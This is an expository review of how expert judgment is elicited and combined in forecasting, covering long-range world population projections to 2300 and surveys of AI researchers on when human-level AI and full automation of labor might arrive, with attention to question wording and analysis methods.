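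Their example is a statistical model that gave Norwegian fertility in 2050 a 95% range of 0.5 to 2.8 children per woman. They point out that a rate of 0.5 would mean that half of women had one child and half had none. If half of the mothers had a second child, two thirds of women would have to be childless. They doubt that anyone could make a plausible case for this, and ask why Norwegian fertility should be so much less predictable than Dutch fertility, which had a range of 1.1 to 2.3.

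This is a useful check on a model, but it treats the total fertility rate as the number of children women end up having. The rate for a single year also falls when many women postpone having children. South Korea's rate dropped to about 0.7 in 2023, well below the lower limit for the Netherlands. This shows that arguments based on past experience can make a range too narrow, though it doesn't make 0.5 likely for Norway.

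Asking experts for arguments probably helps, since writing down a reason against one's own answer improved calibration in the experiment by Koriat and colleagues. But the people who turn arguments into ranges can be overconfident too, and they can't weigh an argument that nobody on the panel has thought of. Lutz, Saariluoma and colleagues therefore seem too optimistic in seeing no particular reason why ranges based on arguments should be biased.

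### Asking about one year given another

Forecasters also need to know how fertility in one year is related to fertility in another, such as whether unexpectedly high fertility in 2050 would still be high in 2100. This affects population size because errors in the same direction add up. In the method of Lutz, Sanderson and Scherbov, fertility in each simulated region follows a straight line to a single target year, so a region with high fertility in that year has high fertility all along. Experts find it hard to state a correlation directly, so Billari and colleagues calculate it from answers to conditional questions.

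In an invented example, an expert answers four questions:

1. What are the central and high values for fertility in 2050? The expert says 1.8 and 2.0.
2. If fertility is 1.8 in 2050, what is the central value for 2100? The expert says 1.8.
3. If fertility is 2.0 in 2050, what is the central value for 2100? The expert says 1.95.
4. If fertility is 1.8 in 2050, what is the high value for 2100? The expert says 2.0.

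The third answer implies that 0.15 of a 0.20 surprise in 2050 would persist until 2100. The fourth adds 0.20 of new uncertainty that arises after 2050. If both years follow normal distributions, the squares of these two parts add up. The distance from the central to the high value in 2100, without knowing what happens in 2050, is therefore

$$\sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.20^2} = 0.25$$

The correlation between the two years is the part that persists divided by this total:

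$$\rho = \frac{0.15}{0.25} = 0.6$$

If "high" means the 90% quantile, the expert's 80% range is 1.6 to 2.0 for 2050 and 1.55 to 2.05 for 2100. The 80% range for the average of the two years is 1.8 ± 0.20. It would be ± 0.16 if the values for the two years were uncorrelated and ± 0.225 if they were perfectly correlated. An answer of 1.8 to the third question would have implied no correlation, and a lower answer would have implied a negative one.

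The forecaster can allow for overconfidence by treating the high value as a less extreme quantile. For Italy, Billari and colleagues treated it as the 75% quantile, so the range from low to high covered only half the probability. In the invented example, this choice would widen the 80% range for 2100 to about 1.3 to 2.3 and leave the correlation at 0.6.

For this first application, Billari and colleagues treated the Italian office's published variants as if they were one expert's answers. The central and high values for fertility were 1.57 and 1.70 in 2030, and 1.58 and 1.75 in 2050, which gave a correlation of 0.81. But nobody had asked the office what it would expect in 2050 if fertility were high in 2030. The team assumed it would expect the high variant, and also assumed how much new uncertainty would arise after 2030, so the correlation largely reflects their assumptions.

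They then compared their range with one based on past forecast errors, holding migration fixed in both cases. The official assumptions gave a 90% range of 58.8 to 69.8 million Italians in 2050, while past errors gave 48.1 to 78.3 million, almost three times as wide. Part of the gap arose because the two methods turned summary figures into birth and death rates at each age differently. Even so, the comparison suggests that treating the high variants as 75% quantiles may not have corrected enough for overconfidence.

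### Combining experts who share information

Billari, Graziani and Melilli later surveyed demographers for *Stochastic Population Forecasting Based on Combinations of Expert Evaluations* (2014) and combined their answers using Bayesian methods, which start from a rough prior belief and update it with data. Here the data were the demographers' answers, treated as imperfect measurements of future fertility, mortality and migration.

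Experts who have read the same research may make the same mistake. The model therefore sorts them into groups according to their answers, and allows each group's average to differ from the truth. Suppose five demographers forecast a fertility rate of 1.4 and a sixth forecasts 1.8. The simple average is 1.47. Assume that the five form one group and the sixth another, and that groups vary around the truth as much as members vary around their group. In units of the variance within a group, the error variance of a group's average is

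$$1 + \frac{1}{\text{number of experts in the group}}$$

The variance is 1.2 for the group of five experts and 2 for the sixth expert, who forms a separate group. If the prior belief is very vague, the model weights each group by the inverse of its variance, so the five together get 62.5% of the weight and the sixth gets 37.5%. The combined forecast is 1.55, and its range is 1.5 times as wide as it would be if each of the six experts formed a separate group.

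Billari and colleagues sent their questionnaire to 30 Italian demographers. Fourteen answered on fertility and immigration, and 16 on mortality and emigration. The combined forecast for 2065 had an 85% range of 48.5 to 63.3 million people, compared with 42.4 to 63.5 million when the team simply averaged the experts' answers.

The narrower range is not necessarily better. The model allows for mistakes shared within a group, but assumes that the groups' mistakes cancel out on average. If all Italian demographers make the same wrong assumption, adding more of them narrows the range without making the forecast more accurate.

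### World population to 2300

The United Nations' *World Population to 2300* (2004) shows how much depends on such an assumption. It projected the population of every country for three centuries, without probabilities. It described projections that far ahead as "little more than guesses" and said they were not forecasts. World population, in billions, developed as follows in the three main scenarios:

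| Scenario | Long-run fertility | 2050 | 2100 | 2200 | 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2.35 | 10.6 | 14.0 | 21.2 | 36.4 |
| Medium | about 2.05 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| Low | 1.85 | 7.4 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

Half a child per woman separates the high and low scenarios in the long run, yet the population in 2300 is 16 times as large in one as in the other. The reason is that small differences compound. If $F$ is the fertility rate and $R$ is the replacement rate, the population after $n$ generations is roughly

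$$P_n = P_0 \times \left(\frac{F}{R}\right)^n$$

The 250 years after 2050 contain about nine generations. With a replacement rate of 2.05, a fertility rate of 2.35 multiplies the population by 3.4 over that time, as in the high scenario. A rate of 1.85 multiplies it by 0.4. In the low scenario the population falls further, to 0.3 times its 2050 level, because fertility is below 1.85 for part of the period.

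When the United Nations extrapolated the uncertainty range of an earlier projection to 2300, the upper limit was 37 billion, close to the high scenario, but the lower limit was negative. A symmetrical range in billions is therefore unsuitable over three centuries, since populations multiply and can't fall below zero. The UN also calculated that the population would reach 134 trillion if every country kept its 1995–2000 fertility.

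### Replacement fertility as a shared anchor

The medium scenario stays near 9 billion because it assumes that fertility in every country eventually returns to replacement, by 2175 at the latest. Before that, fertility falls to 1.85 children per woman in each country where it is not already lower. With fertility at 1.85, the population in the low scenario shrinks by about 0.32% a year. If the medium scenario's population shrank at that rate from its 2050 level of 8.9 billion, about 4 billion people would remain in 2300, so the assumed return to replacement adds roughly 5 billion.

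Little evidence supported that return. Replacement fertility keeps a population constant, but couples don't decide how many children to have with that aim. In the late 1990s, fertility was between 1.1 and 1.2 children per woman in Spain, the Czech Republic and Hong Kong. The United Nations acknowledged that demographers disagreed about whether populations would stabilise, and called its assumed level of 1.85 "somewhat arbitrary".

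In *Forecasting* (1978), the political scientist William Ascher had described this kind of problem as "assumption drag", forecasters' habit of keeping a core assumption after new evidence contradicts it. The assumption of replacement fertility worked like the anchors in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, except that a whole profession shared it.

Replacement fertility was also a convenient assumption for an illustration, because any other constant fertility rate eventually makes a population die out or grow without limit. The United Nations extended its projections to 2300 partly so that the population could stabilise in at least one scenario. But a planner who takes the medium scenario as a forecast may mistake this convenient assumption for evidence that the population will stabilise.

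The UN gradually gave up the assumption that fertility would settle at about replacement level. In its long-range projections based on 1998 estimates, fertility returned to about replacement within roughly a decade after 2050, and in many developing countries it never fell below that level. The next long-range projections, in 2004, allowed fertility to stay below replacement for up to a century. The UN adopted a statistical model of fertility in its 2010 revision, but the model still assumed that fertility in low-fertility countries would rise towards 2.1 children per woman. The 2012 revision replaced that common target with levels estimated for each country.

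By 2004, Norway, the Netherlands, Finland and Austria had published fully probabilistic population forecasts, although some demographers objected that precise ranges suggested more knowledge than anyone had. The UN issued its first official probabilistic projections for all countries on 11 July 2014, according to *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014).

*Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections* (2018) reports that experts as a group had also overestimated how fast fertility would fall in high-fertility countries, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa. The statistical model accounted for the slower decline more fully than the experts' assumptions had.

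## World population to 2300: statistical models corrected by experts, 2015–2026

Demographers had a poor record of forecasting death rates as well as birth rates. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* cites Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel, who found in 2002 that expert forecasts of life expectancy had done badly for 70 years. Since 2015 the United Nations has used a Bayesian statistical model for its official projections instead of fertility and mortality targets set by experts. In *Probabilistic population forecasting* (2023), Raftery and Ševčíková extended this model's projections from 2100 to 2300 and changed the model after nine demographers objected to the first results.

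### How the United Nations' model works

Rennert and colleagues explain that fertility has followed a similar course almost everywhere. Before industrialisation, women in a typical country had four to eight children. Fertility then fell for several decades to a century, and afterwards fluctuated, mostly below replacement. In the United States it was about 7 children per woman in 1800, 1.74 in 1976 and 1.64 around 2020. The model splits each country's history into these three phases, each with its own equations.

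The UN's statisticians estimate all countries together, so the forecast for a country with a short record depends partly on what happened elsewhere. In a simplified, invented example, a country has had low fertility for only ten years, averaging 1.3 children per woman. As a guide to the country's long-run level, this average has a standard error of 0.2. The long-run levels of other countries average 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A Bayesian estimate weights the two figures by the inverse of their variances:

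$$\text{long-run level} = \frac{1.3/0.2^2 + 1.8/0.2^2}{1/0.2^2 + 1/0.2^2} = 1.55$$

If a longer record reduced the standard error to 0.1, the estimate would be 1.40, closer to the country's own average.

The computer then simulates 1,000 to 2,000 future paths of fertility and life expectancy for every country. *Age-Specific Mortality and Fertility Rates for Probabilistic Population Projections* (Ševčíková, Li and colleagues, 2015) describes how to convert each path into birth and death rates at every age. The usual cohort-component calculation then uses these rates to project the population. The UN takes its probabilities from the simulated populations, as Lutz, Sanderson and Scherbov did.

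This procedure still depends on expert judgment. Statisticians decided that there are three phases, and that countries are similar enough for data from one to inform estimates for another. In the example, the second decision alone raises the expected fertility of a country at 1.3 by a quarter of a child. The model also takes estimates of past births and deaths as given, according to *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections*. Those estimates are uncertain where governments don't register all births, and the published ranges leave out that uncertainty. For migration, the UN long assumed that each country's current rate would continue.

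### Nine reviewers object

Raftery and Ševčíková made their projections for the same estimates of the social cost of carbon as the growth survey described earlier. Resources for the Future asked nine demographers to review the preliminary projections and the methods. All nine wrote reviews, and eight presented theirs at an online workshop in October 2018. Rennert and colleagues' account of the review doesn't mention seed questions or ranges from individual demographers.

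*Between 2 and 26 billion?* (Nater, 2023) reports that the draft's 95% range for world fertility in 2300 was 1.66 to 2.23 children per woman. The reviewers agreed that this was too narrow, and that the lower limit in particular was too high, since many countries were already below it. They suggested 1.2 instead. Their objection is a good one, since about a third of the world's people live in countries with fertility below 1.66, according to *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024).

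The draft's range was so narrow partly because of how the model treats low-fertility countries. Fertility there fluctuates around a long-run level, so a very low value tends to be temporary and the uncertainty stops growing after some decades. Surprises in different countries also partly cancel out in the world average. For $n$ equally large countries, each with standard deviation $\sigma$ and with correlation $\rho$ between any two, the standard deviation of the average is

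$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With 200 countries and a standard deviation of 0.3 for each, the world average has a standard deviation of 0.02 if the countries are independent, 0.14 if the correlation between them is 0.2, and 0.3 if they are perfectly correlated.

Raftery and Ševčíková responded by adding a random walk that all countries share. In every period, world fertility shifts up or down by a random amount. These shifts accumulate, so the uncertainty grows over time, and averaging over countries does not reduce it. On the panel's advice, they also gave migration a probability distribution and limited population density, because the draft had produced implausible numbers of people in some age groups in some countries.

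Nater reports that the revised projections have a median world population of 11.1 billion for 2100. The median falls to 10.4 billion by 2200 and to 7.5 billion by 2300. About half of the 2300 figure is in Africa. The ranges for 2300, in billions, are:

| Range | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.8 | 20.5 |
| 95% | 2.3 | 25.8 |
| 98% | 1.7 | 33.9 |

These limits lie close to a log-normal curve, which implies roughly a 44% chance that the world population in 2300 will exceed the 8.2 billion of 2024. Rennert and colleagues show how far the reviewers wanted to move the fertility limit, but they give population figures only for the revised model, so readers cannot tell how much the review changed the population range.

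The 98% range is similar to the span of the UN's 2004 scenarios, 2.3 to 36.4 billion, which Rennert and colleagues find surprising given the different methods. The similarity is weak support for either range, because the UN chose its fertility rates by judgment and the reviewers' judgment helped to set the width of the newer range. *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300* (Gietel-Basten, Lutz and Scherbov, 2013) considers a much wider set of fertility rates, and its scenarios for 2300 run from zero to 86 billion people. The span is this wide partly because fertility moves in the same direction in every country in each scenario.

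Accounts of the 1.2 limit on world fertility differ. Rennert and colleagues describe it as the lower end of a 95% range, which would leave a 2.5% chance of lower fertility. Nater reports that Raftery and Ševčíková assumed fertility would not fall below 1.2, or stay there for long. At 1.2, the population would shrink by about 40% per generation and by 98% over two centuries, and they thought people would probably act long before then.

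The experts may be right that people will respond to population decline in time, but no data support this, because no large population has yet shrunk so far that its survival was in doubt. The low end of the population range therefore rests partly on this belief. It is a much weaker assumption than the UN's old one that fertility would return to replacement level, but it also keeps the projected population from dying out.

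### Did the review correct the model or anchor the panel?

The reviewers had seen 1.66 before they proposed 1.2. In the anchoring experiments described earlier, people's answers moved by 25 to 52% of the distance between two anchors. If seeing 1.66 moved the reviewers' answer a quarter of the way toward it, their unanchored answer would have been about 1.05. If it moved their answer 40% of the way, the unanchored answer would have been about 0.9.

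The real effect was probably smaller, because demographers know far more about fertility than most people know about the population of Chicago. The reviewers may also have had another anchor in mind, since 1.2 is roughly the current average fertility rate in East Asia.

Anchoring is harder to rule out for the central forecast. A reviewer can easily see that a lower limit of 1.66 is odd when so many countries are already below it, but nothing in today's data makes a median of either 7.5 billion or 5 billion look odd for 2300. None of the recommendations that Rennert and colleagues list concerns the median. The demographers may have agreed with it, or they may have had no reason to propose another number.

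Organisers could tell these apart by asking each expert for quantiles of world fertility in 2300 before and after showing them the model. If most of the first answers went well below 1.66, the panel corrected the model. If the first answers varied widely and the second ones clustered around the model's median, the panel anchored on the model. With nine people the comparison would be rough, but the first answers would also give the planner a forecast independent of the model.

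The growth survey used part of this design, since the economists gave their quantiles without seeing the statistical model's results. Their combined range was narrower than the model's, whereas the demographers asked for a wider one. One panel per subject is too few to tell whether the subject or the procedure caused the difference.

Widening the range was probably an improvement, because many countries had already passed the draft's lower limit. But a planner shouldn't count the model and the panel as two independent sources that agree.

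### When fertility recovers matters as much as whether it does

Spears and colleagues instead projected population under stated assumptions, without estimating how likely those assumptions are. They followed the UN's 2022 projection to 2100, then moved each country's fertility by 3% every five years towards a common long-run level and let life expectancy rise to 100 years.

If fertility settles at 1.2 children per woman, world population falls to 1 billion in 2340 and to half a billion in 2380. About 120 billion people have been born so far. In scenarios where fertility never recovers, about 26 billion more are born, which means that about four fifths of all births have already happened.

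In other scenarios, fertility eventually rises to replacement, which stops the decline but doesn't reverse it. If the recovery begins in 2125, the population settles at about 8 billion. If it begins in 2175, and fertility has been very low until then, the population settles at 2 to 4 billion.

Delay reduces the final population through the same compounding as in the UN's scenarios for 2300. With fertility at 1.66 and replacement at 2.05, each generation is 0.81 times the size of the one before. In Spears and colleagues' full calculation, which gives the same result, a 30-year delay makes the final population 19% smaller, and each year of delay reduces it by about 0.7%.

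### What probability of recovery can anyone defend?

Spears and colleagues decline to attach probabilities to their scenarios because this "would communicate false precision". But anyone calculating climate damages has to weight the scenarios, and if demographers don't supply probabilities, people who know less about population may do so instead. When the US government estimated the social cost of carbon, it took five scenarios that came without probabilities and treated them as equally likely. It also assumed that population growth would fall in a straight line to zero by 2300. A 2017 review by the National Academies, which advise the government on science, noted that officials had given no reason for either choice.

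Spears and colleagues cite Raftery and Ševčíková's estimate of a 90% chance that world fertility will be below replacement in 2250 and in 2300. The chance that fertility recovers at some point could be higher than the remaining 10%, because it could recover in 2180 and fall again before 2250.

The 10% also depends on the size of the random walk added after the review. Suppose the central forecast for world fertility is 1.85, replacement is 2.05, and the distribution is normal. The chance of fertility above replacement is then 9% with a standard deviation of 0.15 and 25% with a standard deviation of 0.30. The reviewers were mainly worried about the lower limit, but widening the distribution symmetrically also makes a recovery more likely.

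Past fertility is some evidence against a recovery. Spears and colleagues looked at women born since 1950 who have finished having children. In 27 countries, the average number of children for women born in the same year has fallen below 1.9, and in none has it since risen to 2. If each country had independently had a 10% chance of recovering, the chance of at least one recovery would have been 94%.

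But the countries aren't independent, since many are rich and have similar work patterns, schooling and access to contraception. If they amount to only five independent cases, the chance of seeing at least one recovery falls to 41%, so seeing none is much weaker evidence. The record also covers at most about 30 years of births, and a constant 10% chance of recovery per 30 years would add up to a 50% chance over two centuries.

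Spears and colleagues also review two ways fertility might recover. Governments have tried to raise birth rates with money and services, generally with little lasting effect. People from large families also tend to have more children themselves, which could slowly raise the average. Tom Vogl's research suggests that this tendency is too weak to meaningfully affect a whole population.

A planner can defend a low probability of a worldwide recovery within a few decades. For the two centuries after 2100, probabilities of 10% and 50% both fit the evidence, so a planner should test whether the decision changes between them. The evidence counts against making recovery the central case, which the UN did in 2004.

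### The Global Demography Expert Survey of 2023

In 2023 the UN, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA, a research institute near Vienna) and the European Commission surveyed a much larger group about the factors behind such forecasts. The Joint Research Centre's *Why global demography is important for EU policies* reports that 237 people replied, most of them members of demographic associations. The survey contained 240 statements about fertility, mortality, migration and policy. Respondents could agree, disagree or stay neutral on the policy statements, and rated the rest on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

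Many statements combined a predicted change with its expected effect. One example, from the European Commission's *Global Demography Expert Survey on Drivers and Consequences of Demographic Change*, is that men and women will increasingly share housework and childcare, which is likely to raise fertility. A respondent who agrees with only one of these claims has no clear way to answer.

Respondents also gave numerical estimates of fertility and life expectancy in 2050 and 2100, with 80% ranges. They answered for a country of their choice, so there may be few estimates for any one country.

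*Informing Global Population Projections. A Survey on Experts' Opinions* (Gailey, Goujon and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts were almost unanimous that urbanisation, lower child mortality, and better education and jobs for women reduce fertility where it is still high. They agreed less about countries where fertility is already low. The Joint Research Centre attributes this to a lack of theory. Demographers can explain why fertility falls from six children per woman to two, but they have no accepted account of what happens next. On average, the experts expected fertility in low-fertility countries to remain below replacement in 2100.

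Among the statements on culture in low-fertility countries, experts gave the least support to the claim that groups with large families would make up a growing share of the population and raise fertility. The prediction that all populations would converge on a two-child family ranked second to last in support among seven statements on population policy. The UN's medium scenario of 2004 had assumed this convergence, but two decades later the idea had little support among demographers.

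The survey also partly tests the proposal by Lutz, Saariluoma and colleagues that forecasters should derive ranges from arguments. If arguments determine forecasts, experts who accept an argument for longer lives should also give higher estimates of life expectancy. The Joint Research Centre calculated the correlations between agreement with each argument and the estimates for low-mortality countries, and none was much stronger than 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 means that agreement accounts for only 9% of the variation in the estimates.

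Many weak arguments could still have a sizeable combined effect, and some of the variation arose because respondents chose different countries. But the result gives little reason to think that a panel that agreed on the arguments would also agree on the forecasts. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from demographers' values rather than their evidence.

### How the official forecast has moved since 2014

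The UN's first probabilistic projections, in 2014, gave about a 30% chance that world population would peak before 2100. By 2024 the UN's estimate was about 80%. A change this large doesn't prove the model was bad, because a calibrated forecaster who starts at 30% can later reach 80%, though the chance of this is at most 37.5% (30/80). The event must happen in 80% of the cases where the forecast reaches 80%, so if more than 37.5% of cases got there, the event would happen more than 30% of the time overall.

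The newer figure is close to the 85% that Lutz, Sanderson and Scherbov obtained from experts' ranges in 2001. This supports the experts, though not decisively, because the newer figure is also a forecast. The 2001 forecast put the peak at just under 9 billion, whereas the UN now expects about 10.3 billion. IIASA's recent medium scenario peaks at just over 10 billion around 2080, so the two organisations now differ little on this century.

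The UN's 2024 revision of *World Population Prospects*, still current in early 2026, was the first to project migration probabilistically. The nine reviewers had recommended doing so for the projections to 2300.

Raftery and Ševčíková's projections start from the UN's 2019 figures, which now look too high. China's population, for example, began to fall about a decade earlier than the UN had projected. The UN's 2024 forecast for 2100 is 10.2 billion, compared with 11.1 billion in Raftery and Ševčíková's projections. If the population changed by the same percentage after 2100 as in their median forecast, the lower starting point would reduce the 2300 figure from 7.5 to about 6.9 billion. This is a small change compared with their 90% range of 2.8 to 20.5 billion.

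## Surveys of AI researchers and the effect of question wording, 1972–2026

Demographers have long records of births and deaths, but forecasters of human-level AI have no past cases to fit a model to, so many of them have asked researchers for a date. In 1972 the British AI pioneer Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take for computers to show intelligence at an adult human level. He offered them 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years, and the largest group chose more than 50. Michie's respondents were far more cautious than RAND's automation panel, which in 1964 expected a machine to score above 150 on an IQ test by 1990.

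Several small polls followed between 2009 and 2014. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom questioned 35 people at a 2011 conference in Oxford, and the median date given for human-level machine intelligence was 2050. Vincent Müller and Bostrom then polled four groups and received 170 replies to 549 invitations. The median respondent saw an even chance that by 2040 a machine could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. People who travel to a conference on human-level AI probably think it is closer than most computer scientists do, so these dates may be earlier than the field as a whole would have given.

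In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950, to see whether they showed any expertise. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and current predictions looked much like old ones that had already failed. More than a third predicted that human-level AI would arrive roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also argued that people develop good judgment when they get quick feedback, which nobody gets on the arrival of human-level AI.

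Their evidence gives good reason to distrust any single expert's date. It less clearly shows that experts know no more than laypeople, because laypeople may get their dates from experts. The collection also over-represents people who wanted to publish a prediction.

### Who answers the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, tried to avoid that kind of selection by inviting everyone who had recently published at leading AI conferences. It has now done this four times with nearly the same questions. The surveys of 2016 and 2022 covered two conferences, and the later ones covered five conferences and a journal. The table gives the year by which the pooled forecast reaches 50% for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and for full automation of labor (FAOL):

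| Survey | Replies | Response rate | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts published the latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, only in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 of the replies, after removing people it had invited by mistake. All the respondents analysed had answered before seeing any of the AI systems released in 2025 and 2026.

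Researchers' expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. The 2024 forecast falls within the range of 15 to 25 years that Armstrong and Sotala found common in AI predictions, though this doesn't make it wrong.

With a response rate of 10%, the forecast date depends heavily on who replies. If half of those who reply expect HLMI before 2042, but only 30% of those who don't reply do, then 32% of all the invited researchers expect it by then. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that forecasts differed by background in the 2023 survey, with respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expecting HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. Portfolio adds that the surveys probably under-represent researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences.

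A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* calculated that AI Impacts had paid the 2023 participants about $138,000, or roughly $50 each. The reader suggested inviting a random sample of perhaps 4,000 people and paying each $100. This proposal is sensible, because 1,000 replies from 2,000 people would be better evidence of the field's views than 2,000 replies from 20,000. AI Impacts defends the surveys in its *FAQ* partly by citing a rival survey with a response rate of only 4%, but that doesn't show that a rate of 10 or 15% is high enough to represent the field reliably.

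The change over time is better supported than any single date, because the same kinds of people probably ignored each survey invitation. The HLMI date moved by only a year or two between 2016 and 2022, then came 12 or 13 years closer in the year when ChatGPT became widely known. AI Impacts later recalculated the 2022 date as 2060. Grace and colleagues found that adding four more venues in 2023 had no notable effect on the answers.

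The reason researchers changed their minds is less clear. The 2022 and 2023 surveys also asked about 32 narrower tasks, most of which respondents expected machines to manage within ten years. On average, the dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. If researchers had revised their forecasts task by task, these dates should have moved more. A change in general mood about AI may therefore explain part of the 13-year shift, although the shift could also reflect what researchers learned about how broadly useful language models are.

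### Years or probabilities

AI Impacts randomized the wording of its questions. In 2023, half of the respondents estimated the number of years until a milestone had a 10, 50 and 90% chance of having been reached (the fixed-probabilities wording). The other half estimated the probability that the milestone would be reached within 10, 20 and 40 years, or within 10, 20 and 50 years for full automation of labor (the fixed-years wording). Each respondent saw only one wording throughout the survey.

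The pooled forecast for HLMI reached 50% after 17 years when respondents were given fixed probabilities and after 34 years when they were given fixed years. The published date of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight, so it is a compromise between about 2040 and 2057. The wording doesn't explain the shift since 2022, because even 34 years is less than the 37 years that the two wordings combined gave in 2022.

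Tom Adamczewski published the raw answers in a reanalysis for AI Impacts, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). The median answers were:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
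| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The fixed-probabilities group gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years and a 50% chance within 20. The fixed-years group gives the same probabilities for 10 and 40 years, exactly twice as long in both cases.

The fixed-probabilities group gave earlier dates than the other group at both 10% and 90%, so its whole forecast was earlier. The format dependence that psychologists found in the laboratory doesn't explain this shift. In those experiments, people who gave quantiles produced ranges that were too narrow, which alone would have made the group's 10% date later and its 90% date earlier.

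Anchoring on the years shown doesn't fit the results well either. For FAOL, the fixed-years group saw 10, 20 and 50 years, all shorter than the 70 years that the median respondent in the other group gave for an even chance. Anchoring on these shorter periods should have made the fixed-years group expect FAOL sooner. Instead, that group gave it a 10% chance within 50 years, while the other group's answers imply somewhat over 20%.

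People may instead start their estimates from different points. Someone asked for a year can start from today and count forward, and someone asked for the probability of an unprecedented event can start near zero and work upward. If both adjust too little, as people did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, the first will give too early a date and the second too low a probability. This is a guess, but AI Impacts could test it by asking some of the fixed-years group for the probability that a milestone will *not* have been reached by a given year. If people start low and adjust too little, these respondents' answers should imply earlier dates than those of the rest of the group.

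The fixed-probabilities wording also presupposes that the milestone will be reached. Someone who doubts this can answer 0% under the other wording, but has no natural answer to "in how many years will there be a 90% chance?". The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years, apparently because some respondents entered enormous numbers.

AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports the same effect in 2016 among both AI researchers and workers recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, so it isn't peculiar to researchers. AI Impacts doesn't know which wording gives more accurate dates, so averaging the two is reasonable. Respondents also dated narrower tasks in both wordings, and as machines master those tasks, the results could help show which wording is more accurate.

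### Every task or every occupation

The gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) is much larger than the gap between the two wordings. The HLMI question covers every task, and the FAOL question covers every occupation. For both, respondents are told to ignore jobs for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

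If an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. FAOL should then arrive no later than HLMI, but in the latest survey it was forecast to arrive 56 years later. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know what causes it. They list several possible causes, which the raw answers help to narrow down.

Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", so respondents who expect a war or a collapse could date FAOL later. But the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. Disruption could account for that drop only if the typical respondent saw about a 93% chance that it would prevent automation that would otherwise have occurred, which hardly anyone believes.

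The years shown can't explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts either. People who got the fixed-probabilities wording saw no years, and their median estimate of the time until a 50% chance was still 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL.

A more serious possibility is that some respondents took "full automation of labor" (FAOL) to mean that machines have actually replaced the workers, despite the instruction. Even people who write about the survey make this mistake. Sarma and colleagues, in their review of forecasting methods, describe FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". A commenter on *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* similarly expects FAOL to come somewhat later because feasibility comes before adoption. Researchers working quickly through a long questionnaire could make the same mistake.

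The order of the questions may also matter. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and most often chose computer and mathematical work, their own field. Respondents did not have to think of a difficult task before answering the HLMI question.

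That preparation probably leads people to give later dates, but it could also make those dates more accurate. Doing "every task" means succeeding at thousands of different things, and Bar-Hillel's marble experiment suggests that people will overestimate the chance of that. Someone who has just thought of a job that will be very hard to automate is less likely to make that mistake. But the exercise may instead lead people to give that one job too much weight.

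AI Impacts could test these explanations separately by putting the occupation questions before the HLMI question for one random group and asking another group about adoption and feasibility in two separate questions. Until then, misreading and question order seem the most likely causes, but nobody can say how much each contributes.

The gap between the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) means that one survey can supply two very different headlines. Adamczewski found that people have reported the HLMI date far more widely than the FAOL date, and AI Impacts acknowledged in its *2022 AI expert survey results* that leaving out FAOL biased its headline. A sceptic could as easily have reported only the FAOL date. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, gives median answers of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%,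 50% and 90% chance of FAOL. These round numbers suggest that respondents meant "a very long time" rather than working out a date.

### How the analysis moves the date

AI Impacts fits a curve to each respondent's three answers, then averages all the respondents' probabilities for each year. The average reaches 50% in 2047, a year no respondent gave as an answer. Adamczewski tried other methods for each step.

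AI Impacts used gamma curves, a family of skewed curves with two adjustable parameters. Such a curve can pass through two points exactly but usually not through three. AI Impacts fitted the curves by least squares on the probabilities, which gives a miss of five percentage points the same weight near 99% as near 50%. This can badly distort individual forecasts. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%, raising the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1.

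Adamczewski replaced these with flexible curves that pass through all three points. He is highly confident that this is an improvement, but it hardly changes the pooled dates because the errors for individuals largely cancel out.

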